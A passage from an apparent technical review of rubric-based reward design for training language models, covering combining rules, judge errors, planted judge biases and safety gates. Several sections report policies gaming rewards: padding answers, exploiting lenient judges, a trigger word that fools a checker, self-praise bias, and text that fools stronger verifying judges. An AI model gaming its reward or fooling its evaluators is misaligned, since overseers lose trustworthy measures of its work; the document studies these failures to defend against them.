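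This result extends the earlier ones to a much larger policy, though it appears to rest on one run of each kind. It also differs from them in that the sum at NAVER did produce more of what the rubric specified. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the holistic rating beat the sum even on coverage, so the sum had no advantage.

### Missing penalties or the sum?

The regrouping experiment is the best evidence that the sum itself does harm, because it kept every criterion's wording and still recovered a third of the loss. The holistic version is less conclusive because a judge who gives one overall rating can mark a response down for rambling even if no criterion mentions it. Any improvement may therefore come partly from these extra penalties and partly from removing the sum.

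Some results suggest that missing penalties aren't the whole explanation. The science rubrics had negative weights, and appropriateness fell anyway. NAVER's rubrics also had negative weights for likely errors, yet the answers still got much longer. But penalizing a specific mistake doesn't discourage length, so these rubrics may still have lacked the penalties needed to prevent these problems.

In science, changing the combining rule was not enough. Regrouping the criteria in their original wording or giving a holistic rating recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore limits its claim about changing only the combining rule to medicine and dialogue.

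In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers added one fixed criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion made up between a sixth and a third of the total weight in the additive and ProRubric versions. The table shows appropriateness with and without it.

| Criteria | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Holistic rating |
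|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 26.0 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| With the added criterion | 34.2 | 43.1 | 44.1 |

Adding the criterion to the plain sum gained 8.2 points, almost as much as regrouping the original criteria (8.9). This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because the scores were still summed and only the list of criteria changed. Together, ProRubric and the added criterion gained 17.1 points, close to the 19.0 expected if they worked independently (10.8 from ProRubric alone plus 8.2 from the criterion alone). In medicine, at this model size, both explanations seem to be right, and each accounts for a similar part of the loss.

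The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method, because it covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test, so some of its benefit may come from training closer to the test. The training judge also applied it crudely, penalizing added material more than errors. Even with both repairs, appropriateness was about 10 points below the untrained model's.

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a third reading that draws on both. A summed rubric, like a caption reward with no precision component, measures only recall. Precision here means the share of the response that deserves to be there. The paper's method, FORK, divides a response into units of about one sentence and counts those that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the rubric. Sentences that address the same criterion share its credit, so repetition lowers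 the score. The method does not require a list of possible faults in advance.

FORK then combines precision and recall with a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. With equal weighting, a response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Raising its recall to 1.0 would increase the score only to 0.33.

On RubricHub's medical prompts, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on the usual sum beat its untrained version only 10.6% of the time in comparisons without a rubric. When trained with FORK, it won 68.0% of the time, with similar recall. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions, which warn about long lists, but report that the FORK-trained policy stayed ahead under other instructions too. FORK also achieved higher precision than two simpler fixes that keep the sum: adding general criteria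 for necessity and correctness, and raising the weight of absence criteria. Since FORK changes both what the reward measures and how it combines the results, these comparisons don't show which change contributed more to the improvement.

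## How much of the gaming is the judge's error?

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better responses, either by meeting easy criteria instead of important ones, which exploits the sum, or by writing text that the judge wrongly marks as meeting a criterion. A more accurate judge prevents only the second kind of gaming and usually costs more, so a designer has to know how much of the harm comes from wrong verdicts.

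### Errors a policy can exploit

Some judging errors do little harm. Suppose a judge makes random mistakes, passing 20% of the responses that fail a criterion and rejecting 10% of those that meet it. Responses that meet the criterion then score 0.9 on average and the others 0.2. The gap of 0.7 is smaller than the 1.0 a perfect judge would give, but training still favors responses that meet the criterion.

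*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. It cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a maths test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards.

Errors that the policy can trigger are more dangerous, even if they are rare at first. In work covered by the survey, Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. When the word "python" was enough to make the checker pass a wrong answer, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The policy did not exploit another trigger that worked only half the time.

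### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two training judges on the same rubrics, a weak one (GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and common choice) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked both against a panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On responses from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most disagreements were wrong acceptances. In science, the weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

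To follow these errors through training, the researchers graded responses to 300 test prompts in each domain every 25 steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

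Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 10, 6 and 4, and the whole panel rejects the one worth 6. The exploitation rate is then 6/20, or 30%. If any panel model had accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero.

| Domain | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
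| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising rate can mean more false credits or fewer true ones. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving, so there were fewer true gains. But the weak judge's score kept rising almost until the end, so false credits were also accumulating.

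The damage also appeared on HealthBench, where another model, GPT-4.1, did the grading. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Larger policies had the same problem. With the weak judge, policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

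The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and fails equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–21% may be the panel's error. However, the experts graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, which had not been trained against either judge, so the comparison doesn't show how well the judges grade responses from a policy trained against them.

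The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because they count only unanimous rejections, which is reasonable if the three models seldom make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite Kohli's finding that the votes of nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described how each mistake had happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. One criterion in their data requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. The table shows invented sentences that a judge could wrongly accept as meeting this criterion.

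| Error | Share of cases | Sentence wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion as the whole | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." |
| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "A slightly low blood count is normal in pregnancy." |
| Taking a match of topic for the precise claim | 29.4% | "Pregnancy changes the volume and make-up of the blood." |

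The first sentence leaves out the dilution. The second follows from the required facts, so a knowledgeable judge may fill in the explanation itself. The third is on the right subject but makes neither claim.

Some cases could fit more than one type. In 16.6% of all cases, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. The researchers count these as unstated content, but they could equally be counted as compound criteria that the response only partly met. Moving them would raise the share of partial credit to 52.6%.

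The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in rubric judging. The wording of the criteria may also contribute, because both judges read the same rubrics.

Clearer instructions seem unlikely to solve the problem. The grading prompt already included instructions for the judge to consider every part of a criterion and to pass it only if all parts were met. The one exception was for lists introduced by words such as "including", where a single example was enough.

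Judging each criterion separately may help more. *RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, found this more accurate than judging a whole checklist at once, though GPT-4o still scored only 55.97% on the benchmark's hard cases. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on their medical expert data, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. For a rubric of 30 criteria, separate judging also takes 30 calls per response instead of one.

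### Why compound criteria invite partial credit

Conjunctive groups, like those in ProRubric, stop a policy from making up for an unmet requirement by meeting others in the same group. But the judge then has to check several requirements to give one verdict, which is where partial credit arises.

In the car-accident rubric, listing urgent warning signs is worth 10 of the 233 points in a plain sum. In ProRubric's version, a response that omits them should lose all 59 points of the emergency group. If the judge gives too much credit for the rest of the emergency advice and passes the group anyway, the response loses nothing. The rest of the advice then compensates for the omission through the judge's verdict instead of the formula, and the judge's mistake adds 59 points, compared with 10 in the plain sum. ProRubric still did better than the sum in medicine, so this error doesn't necessarily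 cancel the benefit.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics, instead calls for atomic criteria, each checking one requirement that a judge can decide independently. A designer could combine the two ideas by having the judge mark atomic criteria and a program award the group's points only if all of them pass. A response missing a requirement would then earn the points only if the judge wrongly passed that requirement. But wrong rejections add up. If the judge has an independent 3% chance of rejecting each requirement a response meets, a response that meets all eight in a group gets the points only 78% of the time.

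### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known ones. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

biased score = ordinary score + α × bonus

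The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were particular words, a kind closing phrase, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for a total of eight runs.

They considered exploitation to have started once the bonus clearly separated the two scores and the feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means good responses had the feature less often than poor ones.

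| Bias | Dataset | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | HealthBench | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good work, because training then reinforces both. They say the pattern holds for other bonus sizes, but their figures don't support this. They retested two of the biases, the format on VerInstruct and the particular words on HealthBench. The format had the higher odds ratio, but the policy exploited it much later than the words (step 316 against 133 with α at 0.3, and step 262 against 70 with α at 1.0).

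How often the policy already produces a feature probably matters too. The researchers suggest that the policy never exploited closing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench because it rarely produced them. This fits Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where the damage depended on the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by the advantage it brought.

The difficulty of a feature affected how fast it spread once exploitation began. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the three-part format correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format spread the most slowly, and a larger bonus barely changed its speed.

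A smaller bias mainly delayed gaming. When the bias concerned particular words on HealthBench, cutting its strength, α, from 1.0 to 0.3 moved the start of gaming from step 70 to step 133. Designers who reduce a judge's bias without removing it may therefore see no gaming only because they stopped training early.

The loss in performance depended on the bias. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored 44.4 after training with a bias for particular words, 43.2 with a bias for closing phrases and 36.1 with a bias for self-praise. The first two biases erased most of the improvement, and the third left the policy worse than before training.

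A bonus of 0.5 is large when the ordinary score runs from 0 to 1, and natural biases are presumably often weaker. The formula is also a weighted sum of a hard component and an easy one. A judge's bias therefore acts like a component that the designer never chose, and the policy can use it, like any easy component, to make up for poor work.

### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the cheap judge but is designed to make its errors harder to exploit. At each training step, the method removes a random share of a prompt's criteria from the reward, leaving at least three. All responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same subset, so their totals stay comparable.

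The researchers trained Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, graded responses to prompts from other datasets, HealthBench Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science.

Without dropout, the two judges' scores rose together at first. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. A constant difference in strictness would have left the gap unchanged.

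The table shows the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Domain | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine are small compared with the variation between runs. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. Most of the other results come from single runs.

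Dropout may produce these gains by making a lead that comes from only one criterion less reliable. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 10 points, one through a single criterion worth 10 and the other through ten criteria worth 1 each. If dropout hides half the criteria at each step, both leads average 5 points, but the single-criterion lead is 10 at some steps and 0 at others, while the broad one usually stays between 3 and 7. A trick that fools the judge on one criterion therefore earns a less dependable reward. The researchers offer this explanation as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

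Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in these comparisons. Dropping too many criteria removed the benefit. With 60% dropped, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy scored 27.7, slightly below the version without dropout.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. In medicine, the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected 40.4% of all criteria without dropout, and 37.2% with half the criteria hidden. Both judges graded against rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether dropout reduces faults that no criterion covers.

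### What remains when the judge is right

The best estimate of the judge's share comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' ratings without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. In medicine, training lowered overall quality by about 2.3 points with the weak judge and 1.0 with the strong one. In science, the drops were about 1.7 and 0.3. Using the strong judge avoided more than half the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science.

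These figures come from one run per judge and domain, and the strong judge still made mistakes, so wrong verdicts may account for more of the loss than the figures indicate. The two causes also interact. Medical responses grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak judge and 2.8 times with the strong one, presumably because a lenient judge gives more credit for padding.

An even stronger judge may not remove the remaining errors. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) in which policies exploited ordinary judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write text that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them.

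Even a perfect judge cannot fix a flawed rubric. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. If the rubric asks only for the capital, the judge is right to give full marks. Similarly, a weighted sum can rank a polished but inaccurate summary above an accurate one even when the judge scores every criterion correctly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the panel still preferred the untrained model's responses on most prompts when the panel judged without a rubric.

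## Which other rules for combining scores resist gaming?

A designer who doesn't want the inaccurate summary B to beat the accurate summary A can keep the component scores and change the formula that combines them. The table shows the total scores for the earlier group of four summaries under the weighted average and four other rules, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
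| (Accuracy score alone) | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Weighted average | 0.68 (+0.89) | 0.69 (+1.01) | 0.50 (−1.39) | 0.57 (−0.51) |
| Minimum | 0.50 (+1.61) | 0.35 (−1.15) | 0.40 (−0.23) | 0.40 (−0.23) |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.66 (+1.18) | 0.62 (+0.66) | 0.49 (−1.41) | 0.55 (−0.44) |
| Gate at accuracy 0.5 | 0.68 (+0.93) | 0 (−1.68) | 0.50 (+0.24) | 0.57 (+0.51) |
| Average of scores capped at 0.6 | 0.56 (+1.63) | 0.50 (−0.82) | 0.50 (−0.82) | 0.52 (0) |

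All four alternatives put A first, but they treat B very differently.

### The minimum and the geometric mean

Under the minimum rule, a response's total is its lowest component score, so no high score can make up for a low one. The rule also favors balanced responses, so it picks the summary that scored 0.45 on both accuracy and coverage, which no choice of weights could select.

However, the policy earns nothing for improving any component except the lowest. A's total of 0.50 comes from its coverage and format, so its accuracy could fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the total. The designer's weights also have no effect.

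Under the minimum rule, a response earns credit only if it meets every criterion, which is hard with a long rubric. If a policy meets each of 30 criteria 90% of the time, independently, only 4% of its responses meet them all. About 71% of GRPO groups of eight responses then contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from them. A response also loses its whole reward if the judge wrongly marks one criterion as unmet.

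The weighted geometric mean is a compromise between the minimum and the average. With weights that add up to 1, it is

R = r₁^w₁ × r₂^w₂ × … × rₖ^wₖ

A small gain in a component raises the total in proportion to the component's weight divided by its current score. For B, this ratio is 0.4 / 0.35 = 1.14 for accuracy and 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 for coverage, so a small gain in accuracy raises the total more than three times as much as an equal gain in coverage. For A, which is already accurate, the gain in coverage raises the total more. In the weighted average, the relative effect of equal gains in two components stays the same whatever their current scores.

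The effect on B is small, though. B's advantage is still positive, so training makes B more likely. Raising B's accuracy from 0.35 to 0.40 would put it ahead of A again.

If every criterion is either met or not met, the geometric mean doesn't limit compensation. One unmet criterion would make the total zero, so the designer has to give unmet criteria a small positive score, ε. If the criteria a response meets carry a share S of the weight, its total score is ε^(1 − S). This score rises whenever S rises, so it ranks responses the same way the weighted average does.

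### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme ranks countries with the Human Development Index, which combines scores for health, education and income. The index was an ordinary average until 2010, when the programme switched to a geometric mean so that a high score on one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score on another.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) that the new formula greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country with falling life expectancy could raise its index through even slow economic growth. Ravallion also thought the new index valued extra schooling far too highly, and that another formula could have limited how far a high score made up for a low one without these problems.

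Suppose a country scores 0.40 for health, 0.40 for education and 0.10 for income. If health falls to 0.37 and income rises to 0.11, the ordinary average drops from 0.300 to 0.293, but the geometric mean rises from 0.252 to 0.253. Because income starts at a quarter of the health score, a small gain in income raises the geometric mean about four times as much as an equal gain in health.

A reward could go wrong in the same way, because the geometric mean protects the lowest score, even when that score isn't the most important. If a summary scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.05 on format, a small gain in format counts for 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, while an equal gain in accuracy counts for only 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44. Training would then trade accuracy for better formatting, although the designer gave accuracy four times the weight.

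### Gates

With a gate, the reward is the weighted average if a chosen component reaches a threshold, and zero otherwise. If the gate requires an accuracy of at least 0.5, B's reward is zero, and C and D become more likely instead of less likely.

Once a response passes the gate, a high score on one measure can still make up for a low score on another. A summary with B's polish and an accuracy of 0.5 would score 0.75, more than A's 0.68. The designer could raise the threshold, but then fewer responses would pass, and groups in which none passes provide no training signal.

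*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses conjunctive groups, which act as gates inside the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a gate to the whole total, based on the criteria labelled essential. The total is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two score between 0.5 and 1. For example, a response with essential scores of 1, 1 and 0.7 keeps its weighted sum, but one with 1, 0.7 and 0.7 gets zero. Another gate gives zero for faults such as repetition loops and mixed languages.

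A gate's effect depends on where the designer puts it. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the reinforcement-learning library OpenEnv, describes three ready-made operators:

- **WeightedSum** averages its components, with weights that must add up to 1.
- **Gate** returns zero if a component is below a threshold, and otherwise returns the component's score unchanged.
- **Sequential** evaluates components in order and returns zero as soon as one of them does.

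The tutorial's main example is a reward for code. A Sequential operator requires the program to compile, then to pass half its tests, and only then averages the test and style scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A program that doesn't compile gets zero. The operator also skips any slow or expensive checks that come after a failure, which saves time and money.

Another example puts the compilation gate inside a WeightedSum, with weights of 0.2 for compiling, 0.5 for tests and 0.3 for style. Failing the gate therefore lowers the total by only 0.2. A program that doesn't compile and passes no tests still gets 0.3 for neat spacing, so the policy can make up for broken code with style.

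### Constraints

A constraint asks the policy to keep one component's average at or above a threshold θ while maximizing something else. The usual method adds the constrained component to the main reward with a weight, μ, that changes during training:

R = r_main + μ × (r_constrained − θ)

The designer sets a threshold for the component's average, and the algorithm adjusts the weight μ during training. It raises μ while the average is below the threshold and lowers it towards zero when the average is above. Unlike the adaptive weights in AMRP, which depend on how the components compare with one another, μ depends on how the component compares with the designer's threshold.

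However, the constraint applies to the policy's average accuracy. The four summaries have a mean accuracy of 0.64, so a policy that writes them equally often meets a minimum of 0.6. The weight on accuracy then falls, and training can keep rewarding B. A gate would reject B no matter how accurate the other summaries were.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied constraints to a language model trained on several rewards. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations and rewarded it for matching a reference reply in wording and in intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other measures of the text's wording and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this estimate rose at first and then fell.

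They used these turning points as thresholds, adjusted for the correlation between the two rewards. Their two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing both rewards to their thresholds. One method treated the thresholds as minimums. The other treated them as exact targets, so it could make a reward's weight negative to push a score back down. Over five runs, both methods beat training with fixed weights, and the one with exact targets did slightly better by the end. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

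The method needs a measure of true quality to find the thresholds, and a designer who had one that was quick to compute could train on it directly. Moskovitz and colleagues used the same quality score to find the thresholds and to compare the methods. The comparison is still reasonably fair to fixed weights, because they used as many preliminary runs to choose the weights as to find the thresholds. But the experiments combined only two rewards and used a small, old model, so they are limited evidence for how the method would work with a rubric of 30 criteria.

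*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, but still needed a second, "gold" model to find the threshold. Constraints are also used for safety. Safe RLHF (2024), for example, trains for helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, and uses a separate model to score each.

### Saturating transforms

A saturating transform makes further gains in a component worth less once its score is high. The cap in the table is a crude version that removes most of B's lead on coverage, clarity and format but does not change B's low accuracy score.

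Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smooth version for reward models trained on people's preferences:

u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is a response's reward, r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, and σ turns the difference r − r_ref into the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. The value of u rises almost as fast as r when r is well below r_ref, but barely rises when r is well above it.

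Adding the transformed rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If people's judgments of each quality are independent for a given response, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every quality. Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of beating the reference on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness, while another has 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transform favors the balanced response.

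Wang and colleagues tested this by training a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They compared the transform with the best of nine fixed weightings of the raw rewards. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained on transformed rewards won more often at every distance from the original model.

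The gain appeared even when the policy had changed little and had few opportunities for reward hacking, which suggests that it helped to limit how much a high score could make up for a low one. When the policy had changed more, training on raw rewards led to reward hacking, and the gain grew. In tests with one quality at a time, the transform also made the policy less likely to format answers as lists and tell people to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

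The definition of a win suits a rule designed to produce responses good on both qualities. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the training rewards, so it may share some of their errors.

The designer still has to choose the reference values, which take over the role of the weights. If the reference value for helpfulness is low, the policy soon gains little from being more helpful and concentrates on harmlessness. When Wang and colleagues used the same reference value for every prompt, the transform did worse than the raw reward. The halo effect also breaks the assumption that judgments are independent. Fan and colleagues' clipping limits extreme criterion scores without needing a reference response, but its ceiling depends on the judge's other scores.

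### Fixing a search agent's reward

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (subtitled *What Broke & Why*), describes how a summed reward failed in a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching. The reward had five parts:

- a score, F1, for overlap with the known answer
- a bonus for answers that match the retrieved passages
- a penalty for using many searches
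- a penalty for repeating queries
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the agent matched the passages well, but exact-match accuracy on separate test questions had fallen from an average of about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the responses became uncontrollably long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

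Verma replaced the sum with a gated version:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (passage bonus − penalties)

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so an agent can no longer earn the passage bonus with a completely wrong answer. Training without the gate gave worse results but did not collapse, whereas training on F1 alone collapsed after about 600 steps. Verma had not finished the tests that removed one component at a time, so it is unclear how much each one contributes.

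A good reason to prefer a smooth gate is that a nearly correct answer still gets some reward. Verma prefers it partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but that doesn't matter here because GRPO never differentiates the reward. None of the four completed tests compares the smooth gate with a hard one.

The new formula also gates the penalties, so an agent with a completely wrong answer isn't penalized for repeating its searches. For agents that operate websites, Verma instead recommends always applying penalties for unsafe actions and loops, and gating only bonuses such as efficiency. Rewards for valid tool calls also always apply, because a hard gate would otherwise leave the agent nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

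### Safety as a veto

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, apply a safety gate after calculating the advantages. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to act as a caregiver in conversations with a simulated dementia patient. A judge checks each conversation for serious violations, such as permitting something dangerous. If the judge finds one, the gate replaces the conversation's advantage with a fixed negative value, −λ. Otherwise, the conversation keeps the advantage calculated from its care score.

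Even when every conversation in a group is unsafe, the veto makes all of them less likely, whereas giving each a reward of zero would provide no training signal.

Song and colleagues say that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one, but this holds only if λ is above 5. Their performance advantage adds five components that each range from −1 to 1, so a very poor but safe conversation could score −5.

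| Training method | Violations | Care quality |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the veto | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| Full method (T²-GRPO) without the veto | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| Full method with the veto | 2.1% | 0.82 |

The full method also gives feedback on each turn of the conversation, based on whether the patient becomes calmer and more cooperative, and uses ranks instead of raw scores. The veto alone made the policy safer but slightly worse at care. Adding the veto to the full method reduced violations by more than two-thirds without lowering care quality. A model from a different family graded the test conversations. It used quality criteria from clinical questionnaires, but checked for the same four kinds of violation that the policy had been trained to avoid.

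### GEAR: credit that depends on other criteria

Criteria in a rubric often depend on one another. For example, a response that gets a study's main result wrong shouldn't earn much for explaining what the result implies. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards), which reduces such credit gradually.

Before training, a language model reads each prompt and its rubric and links the criteria that depend on each other. Each link has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of the dependent criterion's score that survives if the other criterion fails. There are three types of link:

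- **Weak prerequisite (λ = 0.6):** suggesting warm compresses makes more sense if the response has identified a likely muscle strain.
- **Strong prerequisite (λ = 0.2):** ruling out low potassium as the cause depends heavily on explaining that the patient's potassium level is normal.
- **Activation (λ = 0):** a criterion counts only if another one shows that it applies.

The adjusted score of criterion i is

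qᵢ = pᵢ × (the product of [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × λⱼᵢ] over the criteria j that it depends on)

where pᵢ is the judge's score between 0 and 1. GEAR starts with the criteria that depend on nothing, works along the links, and then adds up the adjusted scores with the usual weights. In this example, the summary gets the main result wrong but discusses it well.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Depends on | Adjusted score |
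|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the main result correctly | 5 | 0.2 | – | 0.20 |
| Explains what the result implies | 3 | 0.9 | Main result (strong) | 0.9 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.2) = 0.32 |
| Gives an example of the implication | 2 | 0.9 | Explanation (weak) | 0.9 × (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.6) = 0.66 |

The plain weighted average is 0.55, and GEAR's total is 0.33. Hard gates would remove all credit for any criterion that depends on a failed one, leaving a total of 0.10.

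Lv and colleagues trained policies with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts. Qwen3-8B was the training judge and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the final responses. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
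| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

The ranking was the same with Llama-3.1-8B, with averages of 66.6, 64.1 and 73.9. Rewiring the links at random lowered Qwen's average to 65.6, below the plain sum's average, so the choice of links matters. Keeping the right links but using one retention factor for all of them gave 70.0.

A designer can get much of GEAR's benefit without its graph formula by rewriting each dependent criterion to include its condition and then using the plain sum. When Lv and colleagues did this, the average score over both models was 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for GEAR, so rewriting the criteria gave more than half the gain.

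GEAR can also fail to penalize a fault. One of the examples that guide the linking model has an activation link from "Mentions the patient is pregnant" to a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the link is applied literally, a response that recommends the drug without mentioning the pregnancy escapes the penalty, because the retention factor is zero. Verma's gated penalties have the same weakness. An activation link is safer if it depends on a fact in the prompt rather than on something the policy can leave out.

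### Why hard gates lost to the plain sum

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum on all three benchmarks with both models, although gates and conjunctive groups had helped in other experiments. The experiments used different conditions for opening a gate and different methods for testing the result.

| Gate | What decides it | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO's length reward, only for correct answers | A program with the known answer | Competition maths | Higher accuracy, more over-long responses |
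| Conjunctive groups of medical criteria | A judge, for a few groups per rubric | Physicians' criteria kept out of training | A third of the lost appropriateness recovered |
| Song and colleagues' safety veto | A large judge, once per conversation | The same violations, a different judge | Violations down from 7.6% to 2.8% |
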